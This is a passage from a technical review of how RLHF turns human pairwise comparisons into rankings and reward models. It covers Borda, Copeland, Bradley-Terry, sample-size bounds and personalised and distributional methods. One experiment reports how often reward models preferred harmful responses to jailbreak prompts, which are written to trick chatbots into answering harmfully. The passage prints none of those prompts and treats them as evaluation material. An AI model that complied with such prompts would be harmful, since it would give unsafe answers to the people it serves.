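| Two groups, 8 judgements each | 61.8% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Four groups, 16 judgements each | 56.2% | 62.6% | 61.5% |

The pooled Bradley-Terry model was right 74.5% of the time when the two groups agreed and 49.9% when they disagreed. No single score could do better than 50% when they disagreed, because the groups were equal in size and preferred opposite responses. Four other personalised methods did slightly worse than the pooled model with two groups and beat it by at most about one percentage point with four groups.

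CoPL can also handle a new rater without further training by averaging the lists of existing raters who seem to share that person's preferences. In the two-group test, it reached 63.9% after eight judgements from each new rater, compared with 62.8% for the pooled model. With four groups and 16 judgements, it beat the pooled model by about six points.

The main difficulty was scoring new responses, rather than identifying a rater's tastes. The network alone correctly predicted 85–90% of missing judgements about responses it already contained, but accuracy fell to about 63% when the language model scored new responses from their text.

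The simulated raters are also much easier to group than real ones, since thousands of them share exactly the same priorities. In the two-group test, each pair has about three judgements, so the network has many connections between raters. PRISM would provide no such connections, and Community Alignment's shared prompts would suit the method better. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets have the features that personalised training needs.

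*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets and finds that the benefit of personalisation depends on how much raters disagree. Two of the datasets use simulated raters. The third contains judgements of Reddit summaries by the five human raters who labelled the most. Each agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, and almost every personalised method performed about as well as the pooled model.

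Personalisation helped much more with the simulated raters. In the dataset with the strongest disagreement, the methods differed by up to 36%. The best method overall trains one model on both shared and individual preferences. It was up to 6% better than training a separate model for each rater, but it was worse at predicting the choices of unusual raters. One simulated rater agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model predicted this rater's choices successfully, the best method was only partly successful, and the pooled model failed.

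Dong and colleagues also tested new raters who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. A method designed to learn from a few examples nearly matched separate models trained on far more data. But the typical PRISM participant gave fewer than 30 comparisons, and an average Chatbot Arena visitor gives about four. Personalisation also lowered scores on a test of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

Rater identifiers can also help a developer remove careless answers. Cai and Li show each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model, then estimate the user's attentiveness from how often they choose the stronger model's response. They tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. Removing the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% in one test and from 58% to 64% in another. Removing them made no difference when both responses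 came from the same model.

This method assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often. Someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the filter might remove their labels. The simulation could not reveal this problem because one reward model supplied every attentive user's choices.

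## How accurate each method is for a given number of comparisons

Each response in HH appears in one comparison, while each model in Chatbot Arena appears in thousands. The number of comparisons a ranking needs depends mainly on the gaps between Borda scores, because chance can easily swap the order of items with close scores. Shah and Wainwright derive this relationship for randomly drawn pairs and independent answers. Collecting one comparison per rater satisfies the independence condition. Several answers from the same rater provide less information than the same number from different raters, by the design effect given earlier.

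### A guarantee for counting wins

Suppose a developer wants to find the k best of m responses. Let Δ be the gap between the Borda scores of the response in position k and the next one down, and let a be the average number of comparisons per response. Shah and Wainwright prove that counting wins finds exactly the right k responses, with a failure probability of at most 1/m¹⁴, if

Δ ≥ 8 √(log m / a)

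The logarithm is natural. Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons required. The theorem holds for any preference probabilities, including those with majority cycles and those from groups of raters with opposite tastes.

The formula comes from bounding the chance that a response z outside the top k wins at least as many comparisons as a response y that belongs in it. On average, y wins at least aΔ more comparisons than z. The variance of that difference is at most about 2a, so the chance that z wins as many as y is at most about exp(−aΔ²/4). At the theorem's threshold, this bound equals 1/m¹⁶. There are fewer than m² such pairs, so the chance that any of them is ranked in the wrong order is below 1/m¹⁴.

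Shah and Wainwright also prove that if m is at least 7 and the gap is at most (1/7)√(log m / a), any method picks the wrong set at least one time in seven for some population. In their hard case, each of the k best responses beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and all other contests are even. A developer who already knows k − 1 of the best responses must still find the last one among many candidates that look almost the same. A Bradley-Terry model with two reward values describes this population exactly, so the limit holds even if the developer knows that Bradley-Terry is true.

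Counting wins is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. With ten responses and a gap of 0.1, the guarantee starts at about 14,700 comparisons per response, while the impossibility result applies only below about five. The formula counts each response as one of its own rivals, which slightly overstates the requirement for a short list. Another method could need half as many comparisons, or a tenth, without contradicting the theorem.

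The requirement of 14,700 is also much higher than counting needs, partly because it limits the probability of failure to one in 100 trillion. Shah and Wainwright note that replacing the 8 with a 4 still keeps this probability below 1/m², which is 1% for ten responses. The requirement then falls to about 3,700.

Most of the remaining excess comes from the inequalities in the proof. Suppose one response beats each of nine others 60% of the time, the nine are evenly matched, and raters compare every pair equally often. The gap is then 0.1 on Shah and Wainwright's scale. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a tighter bound, which guarantees that counting will find the leader 99% of the time with about 610 comparisons per response. A normal approximation puts the number actually needed near 400.

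The impossibility result is more informative for long lists with few comparisons. In the earlier design, where each of 500 responses appears four times, no method is guaranteed to find the top set reliably unless the scores on either side of the cut-off differ by more than about 0.18. But when 500 scores lie between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores differ by no more than about 0.002 on average. The design's 1,000 answers are therefore too few to pick out exactly the best 50 responses, whichever method the developer uses.

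Allowing some mistakes greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. If up to h of the chosen responses may be wrong, Shah and Wainwright's guarantee depends on the gap between the scores at positions k − h and k + h + 1. Suppose 500 scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and the developer wants the top 125. Allowing 25 wrong choices makes the relevant gap 51 times as large, so the guarantee requires about 2,600 times fewer comparisons. Language model training usually aims to favour good responses in general, so this looser standard is more relevant than recovering an exact set.

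### Choosing the next pair from earlier answers

These results assume that the developer draws all the pairs without looking at any answers. If raters arrive one at a time, the developer can choose each new pair based on earlier answers. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple way to do this. In each round, the algorithm compares every response whose place is still uncertain with another response picked at random from the full list. It then updates the first response's win fraction and computes a confidence interval around it. Once the interval shows clearly whether the response belongs in the top set, the algorithm stops testing it.

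Win fractions still estimate Borda scores because the adaptive algorithm compares each response with others drawn from the full list. It needs fewer comparisons overall because it makes fewer for responses that are obviously good or bad. Up to constants and logarithms, drawing all pairs in advance takes m/Δ² comparisons, while the adaptive algorithm takes the sum of 1/Δ(y)² over all responses, where Δ(y) is the distance of response y from the cut-off. If ten scores are evenly spaced and the developer wants only the best response, this sum is about a quarter of m/Δ². If the top responses all have one score and the rest all have another, every response is equally hard to place, and adapting doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

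Heckel and colleagues also prove that when a Bradley-Terry model is true, an algorithm that assumes it can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided no response is almost certain to beat another. When outcomes are almost certain, ranking is more like sorting a list. A sorting algorithm can then find the best of m responses with about m log m comparisons, while their own algorithm needs about m² log m.

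In their simulations with ten items, the adaptive algorithm needed fewer comparisons than two algorithms designed for models like Bradley-Terry, except when the outcome of the most one-sided contest was nearly certain. When the researchers replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers, the other two algorithms often failed and the adaptive one did not.

In practice, the gain may be small. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compares this method with plain counting on budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons and finds almost no difference in the accuracy of the Borda scores. The confidence intervals were so wide that many pairs remained unresolved, so the algorithm could rarely stop early. Adaptive comparison also takes longer, because each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

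### Tests in which counting beat a Bradley-Terry method

Shah and Wainwright tested counting against Spectral MLE, an algorithm that starts from random-walk scores like those described earlier and then adjusts them to fit the Bradley-Terry model better. They simulated several comparisons of every pair among 500 items and used each method to find the best 125. They ran 50 trials for each of six kinds of preferences.

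| Simulated preferences | Counting wins | Spectral MLE |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Always right | Always right |
| Thurstone | Always right | Always right |
| Bradley-Terry, except for one item that beats a quarter of the others and loses to the rest | Always right | Failed |
| A consistent order that follows no reward formula | Always right | Often failed |
| Two groups of people with opposite Bradley-Terry rankings | Always right | Often failed |
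| Bradley-Terry with too few comparisons | Fewer errors | More errors |

Counting easily handled the two opposed groups, the case most like preference training. Shah and Wainwright conclude that counting is more robust than methods that rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It was also at least 100,000 times faster.

But these simulations cannot show that counting is more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. When every pair is compared equally often, the two methods give the same ranking for any sample that has a finite fit. So whenever counting was right and Spectral MLE was wrong, a full maximum-likelihood fit would have been right. The failures come from the way Spectral MLE estimates the rewards, probably because its random-walk scores weight wins over strong opponents more heavily. The item that beats only a quarter of the others has a Borda score of about 0.25, but if the items it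 beats are the strongest, a random walk will visit it often.

Chen, Gao and Zhang (*Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, 2020) show that the choice of fitting method matters even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. For randomly drawn pairs, they prove that plain maximum likelihood has the smallest possible constant in the number of comparisons needed to find the top k items. The spectral method has a larger constant whenever the rewards can differ by more than a vanishing amount. An earlier experiment found the two methods almost equally accurate, but its items had only two reward values, which hides the difference.

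Shah and Wainwright's other tests used real answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The questions had correct answers, so there was a true order to recover.

| Task | Items | Comparisons | Comparisons per item | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which two cities are further apart? | 16 | 408 | 51 | 17% |
| Which piano key is higher? | 10 | 265 | 53 | 20% |
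| Which text has more spelling mistakes? | 8 | 184 | 46 | 40% |

The workers' pairs were drawn at random, so some pairs came up more often than others, and counting no longer exactly matches maximum likelihood. The researchers also repeated the analysis on random samples of the data, down to a tenth of the comparisons, or about five per item. Counting consistently made fewer mistakes than Spectral MLE in choosing the top quarter. This is better evidence for counting with sparse data, but the Bradley-Terry method was again Spectral MLE. The tasks also involved mistakes about facts, whereas raters in preference training may want different things.

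### A simulation in which Bradley-Terry beat counting

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* reports the opposite result for a small budget. Its simulation has 100 items whose true values follow a normal distribution. An item's chance of winning a comparison depends on the difference between the two items' values, and close contests often end in a tie, which counts as half a win for each. Accuracy here is the correlation between estimated and true values.

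With about 550 random comparisons, or 11 per item, a Bradley-Terry fit was more accurate than counting wins. When each of the 4,950 pairs was compared once, counting wins reached a correlation of about 0.96. In the paper's tests with larger numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed about 20,000 comparisons to match counting wins with every pair covered.

The result probably means that counting with full coverage keeps a small lead at equal budgets until both methods have about 20,000 comparisons, not that counting needs only a quarter of the data. The paper also states that the other methods perform similarly with the same 4,950 comparisons. Full-coverage results exist only at multiples of 4,950, and 20,000 comparisons is about four complete rounds.

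The simulation also differs from Shah and Wainwright's tests in ways that favour Bradley-Terry. Each item has a single true value, and there are no individual raters whose tastes could differ. The simulation scores methods on the spacing of the values as well as their order, whereas Shah and Wainwright count a choice of top items as right or wrong and allow no ties. The simulation's Bradley-Terry algorithm starts with all rewards equal and takes only 20 small steps, so with 11 comparisons per item it probably stops well short of the best fit. Stopping early works like a penalty on large rewards, which may have helped Bradley-Terry.

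### Luck in the draw of opponents

These results are consistent once we separate two sources of error in a win fraction. One is unpredictability in raters' answers. The other would remain even if those answers were perfectly predictable, because a response could do well by happening to meet weak rivals. Random pairing removes this advantage on average, but not from any one small sample.

Suppose response y meets a randomly drawn rival z. The outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and its average is the Borda score b. Its variance is b(1 − b), which splits into two parts:

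b(1 − b) = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P

Here P is P(y over z), and the average and variance are both taken over the possible rivals. The first part is the uncertainty about the result once the rival is known, and the second is the uncertainty from which rival happens to be drawn.

If a middling response's win probabilities against its rivals are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, its Borda score is 0.5 and the total variance of one comparison's result is 0.25. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, or 0.8²/12 = 0.053, so the random choice of rival accounts for 21% of the total. If the probabilities run only from 0.3 to 0.7, it accounts for about 5%. In the 100-item simulation, an item two standard deviations better than its rival has about a 90% chance of winning, so the share for a middling item is again about a fifth, ignoring ties.

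Comparing y with every rival equally often removes this part of the variance. A Bradley-Terry fit can also remove it when pairs are random, because the fit adjusts for which rivals y was compared with. If the model is true and the rivals' rewards are known, each comparison provides P(1 − P) units of statistical information about y's reward, or 0.197 on average. The variance of the estimated reward is then 1/(0.197a). A small change in the reward changes the Borda score by 0.197 times as much, so the variance of the implied Borda score is 0.197²/(0.197a) = 0.197/a, the same as for counting with full coverage.

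| Estimate for the middling response | Variance of the estimated Borda score | Relative number of comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw number of wins, random pairs | 0.50/a | 2.5 |
| Win fraction, random pairs | 0.25/a | 1.3 |
| Win fraction, every rival equally often | 0.197/a | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry, random pairs, rivals' rewards known | 0.197/a | 1 |

The raw number of wins is the least accurate because random pairing gives some responses more comparisons than others, and those responses tend to collect more wins. On a long list, the number of wins has a variance about equal to its mean, which is 0.5a here. Dividing by the number of appearances removes most of this error. In the simulations that accompany their tighter bound, Chen and colleagues found that counting wins was less accurate than Spectral MLE when few of the possible comparisons were observed, and that dividing by the number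 of comparisons made up for this. The 100-item simulation avoids the problem by giving every item the same number of comparisons when it counts wins.

A Bradley-Terry fit uses only each item's number of wins, as counting does, and the list of which pairs were compared, so its advantage comes from that list rather than from who beat whom. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) sets out the classical result that the numbers of wins are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain all the information in the results about the rewards if the model is true. For example, suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves each item's number of wins unchanged, so the fitted rewards don't change either.

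In practice, the rivals' rewards have to be estimated too. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, show that the error in the estimated reward gap between two responses depends partly on the effective resistance between them, which is calculated by treating each comparison as a wire in an electrical circuit. The resistance is low, and the estimate accurate, when many short chains of comparisons connect the two responses.

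This lets us estimate when adjusting for opponents is worthwhile. On a long list where every response has exactly *a* comparisons with random rivals, and all comparisons are about equally informative, uncertainty about the rivals multiplies the Bradley-Terry variance by roughly (*a* − 1)/(*a* − 2). With 11 comparisons per response, this factor is 1.11. Luck in the draw of rivals multiplies the variance of counting by 1.27, so Bradley-Terry should be slightly more accurate, as it was in the 100-item simulation. With four comparisons per response, the Bradley-Terry factor is 1.5 and counting should do better. The two methods should be equally accurate at about six comparisons per response. That number is only a rough guide because we are applying a large-sample formula to small samples, and it is higher if win probabilities are less spread out.

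With 99 comparisons per response, the factor is 1.01, so Bradley-Terry on random pairs should be almost as accurate as counting with full coverage. This is another reason to doubt that Bradley-Terry needs four times as much data. When the model is wrong, the adjustment removes less of the luck. The ranking still approaches the Borda ranking as the data grow, provided pairs are drawn at random.

For most purposes, the choice between win fractions and a Bradley-Terry fit changes the number of comparisons needed by perhaps a quarter. But if some items systematically face stronger opponents than others, this causes a bias that more data doesn't remove.

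### Why majority winners need more data

A Borda score is an average over rivals, so errors in individual contests partly cancel. Condorcet and Copeland methods depend on the winner of each contest, so errors don't average out. In the earlier example, one response beats each of nine others 60% of the time. Counting wins across all comparisons, as Borda does, identifies that response 99% of the time with about 46 comparisons per pair, or 2,050 in total. For a 99% chance that the data show it winning a majority against all nine rivals, the developer needs about 225 comparisons per pair, or 10,100 in total.

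For populations of this kind, the ratio between these requirements is about m/2, which is five with ten responses and 250 with 500. A full Copeland ranking can be even harder to estimate. In the ten-response example, the other nine responses are exactly evenly matched, so their estimated Copeland scores never converge, however many raters answer.

In the running example, with comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, about 50 in total are enough for B to get more wins than A 95% of the time. But the developer needs about 6,800 comparisons between A and B to show with the same reliability that a 51% majority prefers A to B.

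A developer who can choose pairs one at a time can check for a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other, without comparing every pair. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) describes a two-stage search. The first stage is a knockout tournament, which a Condorcet winner must win if one exists. The second stage compares the tournament winner with the responses it hasn't met. If the tournament winner loses any of these comparisons, there is no Condorcet winner.

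This takes at most 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2 contests, a formula that *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) traces back to a 1997 paper. That is 15 of the 45 possible contests for ten responses, and 990 of the 124,750 for 500 responses. But one wrong result in the knockout can eliminate the real winner, so each contest has to reveal the true majority, which may require hundreds or thousands of raters.

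*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad and Thuot, 2026) studies the search with noisy answers, assuming that a Condorcet winner exists. Because that winner beats every other response, the developer can rule out any response that loses to another, even if that opponent isn't the winner. Using each response's clearest defeat takes the fewest comparisons. The developer needs comparisons both to find these informative contests and to repeat them until the result is certain enough.

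In the running example, the developer can rule out C after very few comparisons, because every rater prefers B to C. B loses only to A, by 51–49, so the developer can't rule it out with fewer comparisons than it takes to detect that margin. The most comparisons are saved when the winner wins narrowly but its rivals lose heavily to each other.

The extra cost of majority methods comes from seeing only one pair at a time. If each rater ranks the whole list, every rater contributes to every contest. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives the same upper bound on the number of sampled voters for Borda and for maximin, a rule that chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one. For a margin of victory ε and a failure probability δ, the bound is

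(9 / (2ε²)) × log(2m/δ)

With ten responses, a margin of 10% and a 1% failure probability, either rule requires about 3,400 voters. That number grows only logarithmically with the number of responses. However, each voter must give a full ranking, which is realistic for five responses but not for 500.

### Fitting a model and then ranking by predicted win rate

Some methods combine the two approaches. They fit a model to the observed comparisons, use it to predict the result of every possible comparison, and score each response by its average predicted win rate. This average is an estimated Borda score that gives equal weight to every other response, including those it was never compared with.

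*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this average the round-robin winning percentage. When all the Bradley-Terry rewards are finite, the average gives the same ranking as the rewards, and it can still rank responses when some rewards are infinite. If the data do not determine how two responses compare, the predicted result between them is arbitrary, and the average moves responses with many such pairings towards the middle of the ranking.

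The predictions can also come from a more flexible model, such as the one in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, which alternates between fitting the rewards and fitting the win-probability curve. In simulations with 25 to 400 players, where the true curve was not logistic, ranking by predicted win rate usually matched the results of unseen contests better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit did. Part of the improvement came from declaring ties when the data were too weak to separate two players.

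The gains also appeared in most tests on football, baseball and tennis results. The tennis data resemble sparse preference data because they include only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairings of 457 players. Because the method is flexible, repeating its two steps too many times made the predictions worse, so the number of repetitions had to be chosen by testing on held-out results. Only part of the improvement came from a better curve. With few players and few matches, the ordinary fit did badly because it gave some players extreme rewards, a problem that a penalty would also reduce.

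Neither hybrid helps find a Condorcet winner that Borda ranks below another response. Both models put the responses on a single scale and never predict that a majority will prefer the lower of two responses. In the running example, the Bradley-Terry fit predicts that B will beat A, so applying the Copeland rule to its predictions still puts B first.

Other methods don't place responses on a single scale. *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* (2019) describes a procedure that treats the preference probabilities as a table with missing entries and fills them in with a low-rank model, which represents each response with a few numbers instead of one. The procedure then marks each contest as a win or a loss and ranks the responses by Copeland score. Fang and colleagues also point to this kind of table completion as a way to relax the Bradley-Terry model. Table completion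 lets a developer apply a majority rule without observing every pair, but only if the low-rank assumption is accurate enough to put each contest on the correct side of 50%. An error of just over one percentage point can reverse a 51% majority.

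## What each rule discards about disagreement

Ten responses have 45 preference probabilities, one for each pair. A Borda or Copeland ranking reduces these to ten scores, and a maximal lottery reduces them to ten probabilities. Populations that disagree in different ways can therefore get the same result, and the rule determines which differences are lost.

### Contests, cycles and majorities

Borda scores keep each response's average result and drop the results of individual contests. Suppose that in the running example A beats B 49% of the time instead of 51%, B beats C 98% of the time instead of 100%, and C beats A 47% of the time instead of 49%. Each response gains two percentage points in one contest and loses two in the other, so the Borda scores are still 0.745 for B, 0.510 for A and 0.245 for C. But B now beats both A and C, so it replaces A as the Condorcet winner. A Bradley-Terry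 model fit to evenly drawn pairs also gives the same rewards in both cases. Its predictions for individual contests are derived from the averages, so they add no information.

Borda scores can hide cycles in the same way. In Conitzer and colleagues' 23-voter cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the Borda scores are 0.54 for C, 0.52 for B and 0.43 for A. A population without a cycle would have the same scores if C beat B 51% of the time, C beat A 57% of the time and B beat A 56% of the time. A developer who has only the scores can't tell whether C beats both alternatives or the majority preferences form a cycle.

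Copeland scores also ignore the size of each majority. All three answers in the cycle tie, although one majority is a single vote and another is seven.

A maximal lottery, the mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, does use these margins. When three responses form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here A's weight is 3 because B beats C by three votes, B's is 7 because C beats A by seven, and C's is 1 because A beats B by one. The lottery therefore picks B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, and it wins half the votes on average against any one of the three. C has the highest Borda score but the smallest probability. Most of its score comes from its large win over A, and it loses to B, which the lottery picks most often.

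When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the running example it returns A every time, as it would if A's majorities were 99%, and it doesn't rank B against C. If two raters in every hundred changed their minds about A and B, the lottery would switch entirely to B. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) object to outcomes that ignore the minority like this. They suggest that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a fairer model would return it 60% of the time. They prove that a mix of responses can match every preference probability this way only if a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly.

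None of these rules uses information about which answers came from the same rater. Suppose half the raters rank three responses X, M, Z and the other half rank them Z, M, X, so M is everyone's second choice. In another population, half rank them M, X, Z and half Z, X, M, so X is everyone's second choice. Every pairwise preference probability is 50% in both populations, so each rule treats them alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to show what these probabilities leave out. A developer could distinguish the populations with two comparisons from each rater.

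### Arguments about Borda

Borda rewards broad acceptability only indirectly. People who favour it would choose B in the running example because nobody ranks B last. In the population where M is everybody's second choice, however, all three responses have a Borda score of 0.5, even though X and Z each come last for half the raters. The raters who rank X first offset those who rank it last, so a compromise wins only if its average position is better.

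Borda also has the advantage of using the size of every majority. If A's share against B falls from 51% to 49%, their Borda scores each change by 0.01, while Copeland and maximal lotteries replace A with B. Borda also needs far less data than methods that depend on finding the winner of each contest.

The drawback of adding up all the margins is that the order of two responses can depend on a third. Without C, every rule prefers A to B. With C included, Borda puts B first, although nobody's opinion of A and B has changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this against Borda, because they think an option that cannot win should not decide between two others. A defender could reply that C provides evidence that the minority dislikes A more than the majority dislikes B. The 49% rank A below C, which everybody ranks below B, whereas the 51% rank B directly below A. This evidence is only suggestive,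 because ranks don't measure strength of feeling.

The complaint about blandness is most serious when people want originality. If 51% of raters rank an unusual poem first of three and 49% rank it last, Borda picks a competent but forgettable poem that everybody ranks first or second. But for a question about medication, an answer that nobody objects to may be what the developer wants. Majority rules such as Copeland and maximal lotteries help an unusual response only if most people like it, so they also reject the unusual poem if 40% rank it first and 60% rank it last.

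Siththaranjan and colleagues add that Borda can reward dishonest answers. In the running example, suppose the 51% who favour A falsely say they prefer C whenever they compare it with B. B's score falls to 0.49 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins with 0.51. This is risky because if the other group did the same, C would win easily without being anyone's first choice. Raters would also need to know roughly what everyone else thinks, and paid raters judging a few random pairs probably don't.

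### Hidden context

The most common objection to Borda is that it can rank another option above the majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues strengthened this objection in 2023 by studying hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and circumstances, the standard the rater was applying, and simple error.

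In one of their examples, three responses have the following utilities. (Unlike the paper's scores, those below leave out the half-win for comparing a response with itself.)

| Share of raters | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Borda and Bradley-Terry both put E first, even though D is the first choice of 60% of raters and has more than twice E's average utility. In every contest, most raters prefer the response with the higher average utility.

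But the majority is right to prefer D here only because it values D so highly. If D were worth 4 to the first group instead of 10, every ranking would stay the same, but D's average utility would be 2.4 and E would be the better choice. A developer who saw only the rankings could not tell which case applied.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain how Borda treats strong preferences. A response's Borda score is the average, over raters, of its percentile among each rater's utilities for all the responses. The first group in the table values D far above E, but D's percentile for them would be the same if its utility were 3.1, because it would still be at the top of their lists. Using percentiles loses information about people with a great deal at stake, such as the students in the Pell Grant example, but it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result.

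Borda does rank responses by average utility under some conditions, for example when each response's utility varies around its average in the same way, independently of the others, with a distribution that is not too unusual. The utilities in the table don't meet this condition because opinions of D vary widely, while everybody gives F the same value.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the reward model gives response y an average score μ(y) and a spread s(y). The chance that y beats z is then

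Φ( (μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training uses the same comparisons as before and makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

The extra number lets the first version match the running example as closely as we like, which no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can do. If A has a wide spread, B and C have almost none, and B's average is a tiny amount above C's, then B nearly always beats C, while A beats each of them about half the time. If A's average is slightly higher than theirs, A beats each of them 51% of the time. Ranking by average score puts A first, but a cautious developer who ranks by a low percentile of each range would put B first.

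A good fit doesn't prove that people disagree, though. A's results could also come from raters who can't judge A and choose at random. Because of Shirali and colleagues' result about anonymous comparisons, a developer can't in general use the predicted spread to measure how much people differ. This version also can't represent a cycle, because the response with the higher average always wins the majority.

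The researchers tested the method on HH, whose raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model could often predict the standard from the prompt, so the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and gave them 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe response and one harmful one. The responses were to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully.

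| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
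| Ten scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the first percentile, which penalises responses with a wide range. When responses were ranked by average, both new models did worse than the standard one, so predicting a range did not help by itself. There were only 187 pairs, so the fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is a difference of 22 pairs.

The method also detected that the data mixed two standards. In the first version, differences between responses' averages accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both. But the researchers created this sharp conflict on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could detect ordinary differences in taste. It also tested only reward models, not language models trained with them.

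### Majority labels turn Bradley-Terry into Copeland

A developer who wants majorities to decide can keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change the labels. If several raters judge each pair, the developer can replace their judgements with one label for the response most of them chose. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent developers already do this, treating the minority's judgements as noise.

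The effect follows from the earlier result that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their wins when every pair is compared equally often. Each pair now has one label, so a response's wins are its Copeland score, and a higher Copeland score means a higher reward. Xiao and colleagues prove this and call the method Copeland RLHF. It ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. If all the majority preferences fit a single ranking, it returns that ranking.

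In the running example, the labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, so A comes first. A Condorcet winner wins every label it appears in, so the fit needs a penalty on large rewards to keep them finite. The penalty does not change the order here.

The method follows the population's majorities only if enough people vote on each pair. If three random raters judge A and B, the label goes to A 51.5% of the time, barely more than the 51% with one rater. With 101 raters, it goes to A about 58% of the time.

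### When each pair has one label

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary preference training already follows the majority. Developers usually pay for only one judgement of each pair, so a response gets either 0% or 100% of the observed votes, and the majority label matches the raw label. Standard Bradley-Terry fitting is then the same as Copeland RLHF. They prove that, if exactly one rater judges every pair, the fit ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, and they offer this as an explanation of why preference training works well.

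The theorem is correct, but its majorities are counted over the observed labels. The Condorcet winner is whichever response won all its comparisons in the dataset, which may not be the response most people prefer. We can test the difference on the running example by having a different random rater judge each of the three pairs. B always beats C, so only A's two comparisons can vary.

| A's two comparisons | Chance | First place |
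|---|---|---|
| Beats B and C | 26% | A |
| Beats B, loses to C | 25% | Three-way tie |
| Loses to B, beats C | 25% | B |
| Loses to B and C | 24% | B |

A is the population's Condorcet winner, but it comes first only 26% of the time, compared with 49% for B. The problem gets worse with longer lists. A response that 60% of raters prefer to each of nine rivals has only a 1% chance of winning all nine labels. If a single rater judged all three pairs in the running example, A would come first 51% of the time, but the result would be just that rater's ranking.

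A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose thousands of prompts ask for the same choice between A, B and C in slightly different words, each with one random rater per pair. If the model scores similar prompts similarly, these labels in effect become repeated votes on the same three contests. A wins 51% of its labels and B wins 74.5%, so the model ranks B above A, as Borda does. Having one label per pair therefore doesn't make the trained reward model follow the majority of the population. Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement with majorities as largely a side effect of the cost of labels, and recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several raters per pair.

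### How much average utility a rule can lose

All these rules lose information about strength of preference. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can lower average utility. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1 and a rater chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where σ is again the logistic function. The choice sharpness η sets how closely choices follow utilities. At η = 5, a rater comparing the best possible response with the worst possible one picks the worst 0.7% of the time.

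If the chance of choosing y increased in a straight line with the utility gap, the average win rate would reveal the average utility gap exactly, and Borda would always find the best response. The logistic curve is steep near zero and flattens out, so one person's strong preference adds less to the win rate than many weak preferences with the same total utility. The proof measures how far the curve is from a straight line. Its slope at zero is η/4, and its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is σ(η) − ½. Writing U(y) for the average utility of y, the proof shows that

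P(y over z) − ½ ≤ (η/4) U(y) − (σ(η) − ½) U(z)

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against any response, including the one with the highest average utility. If we put the lottery in place of y and the best response in place of z, the left side is at least zero. Rearranging shows that the best response's average utility is at most K times the lottery's, where

K = (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½) = (η/2)(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

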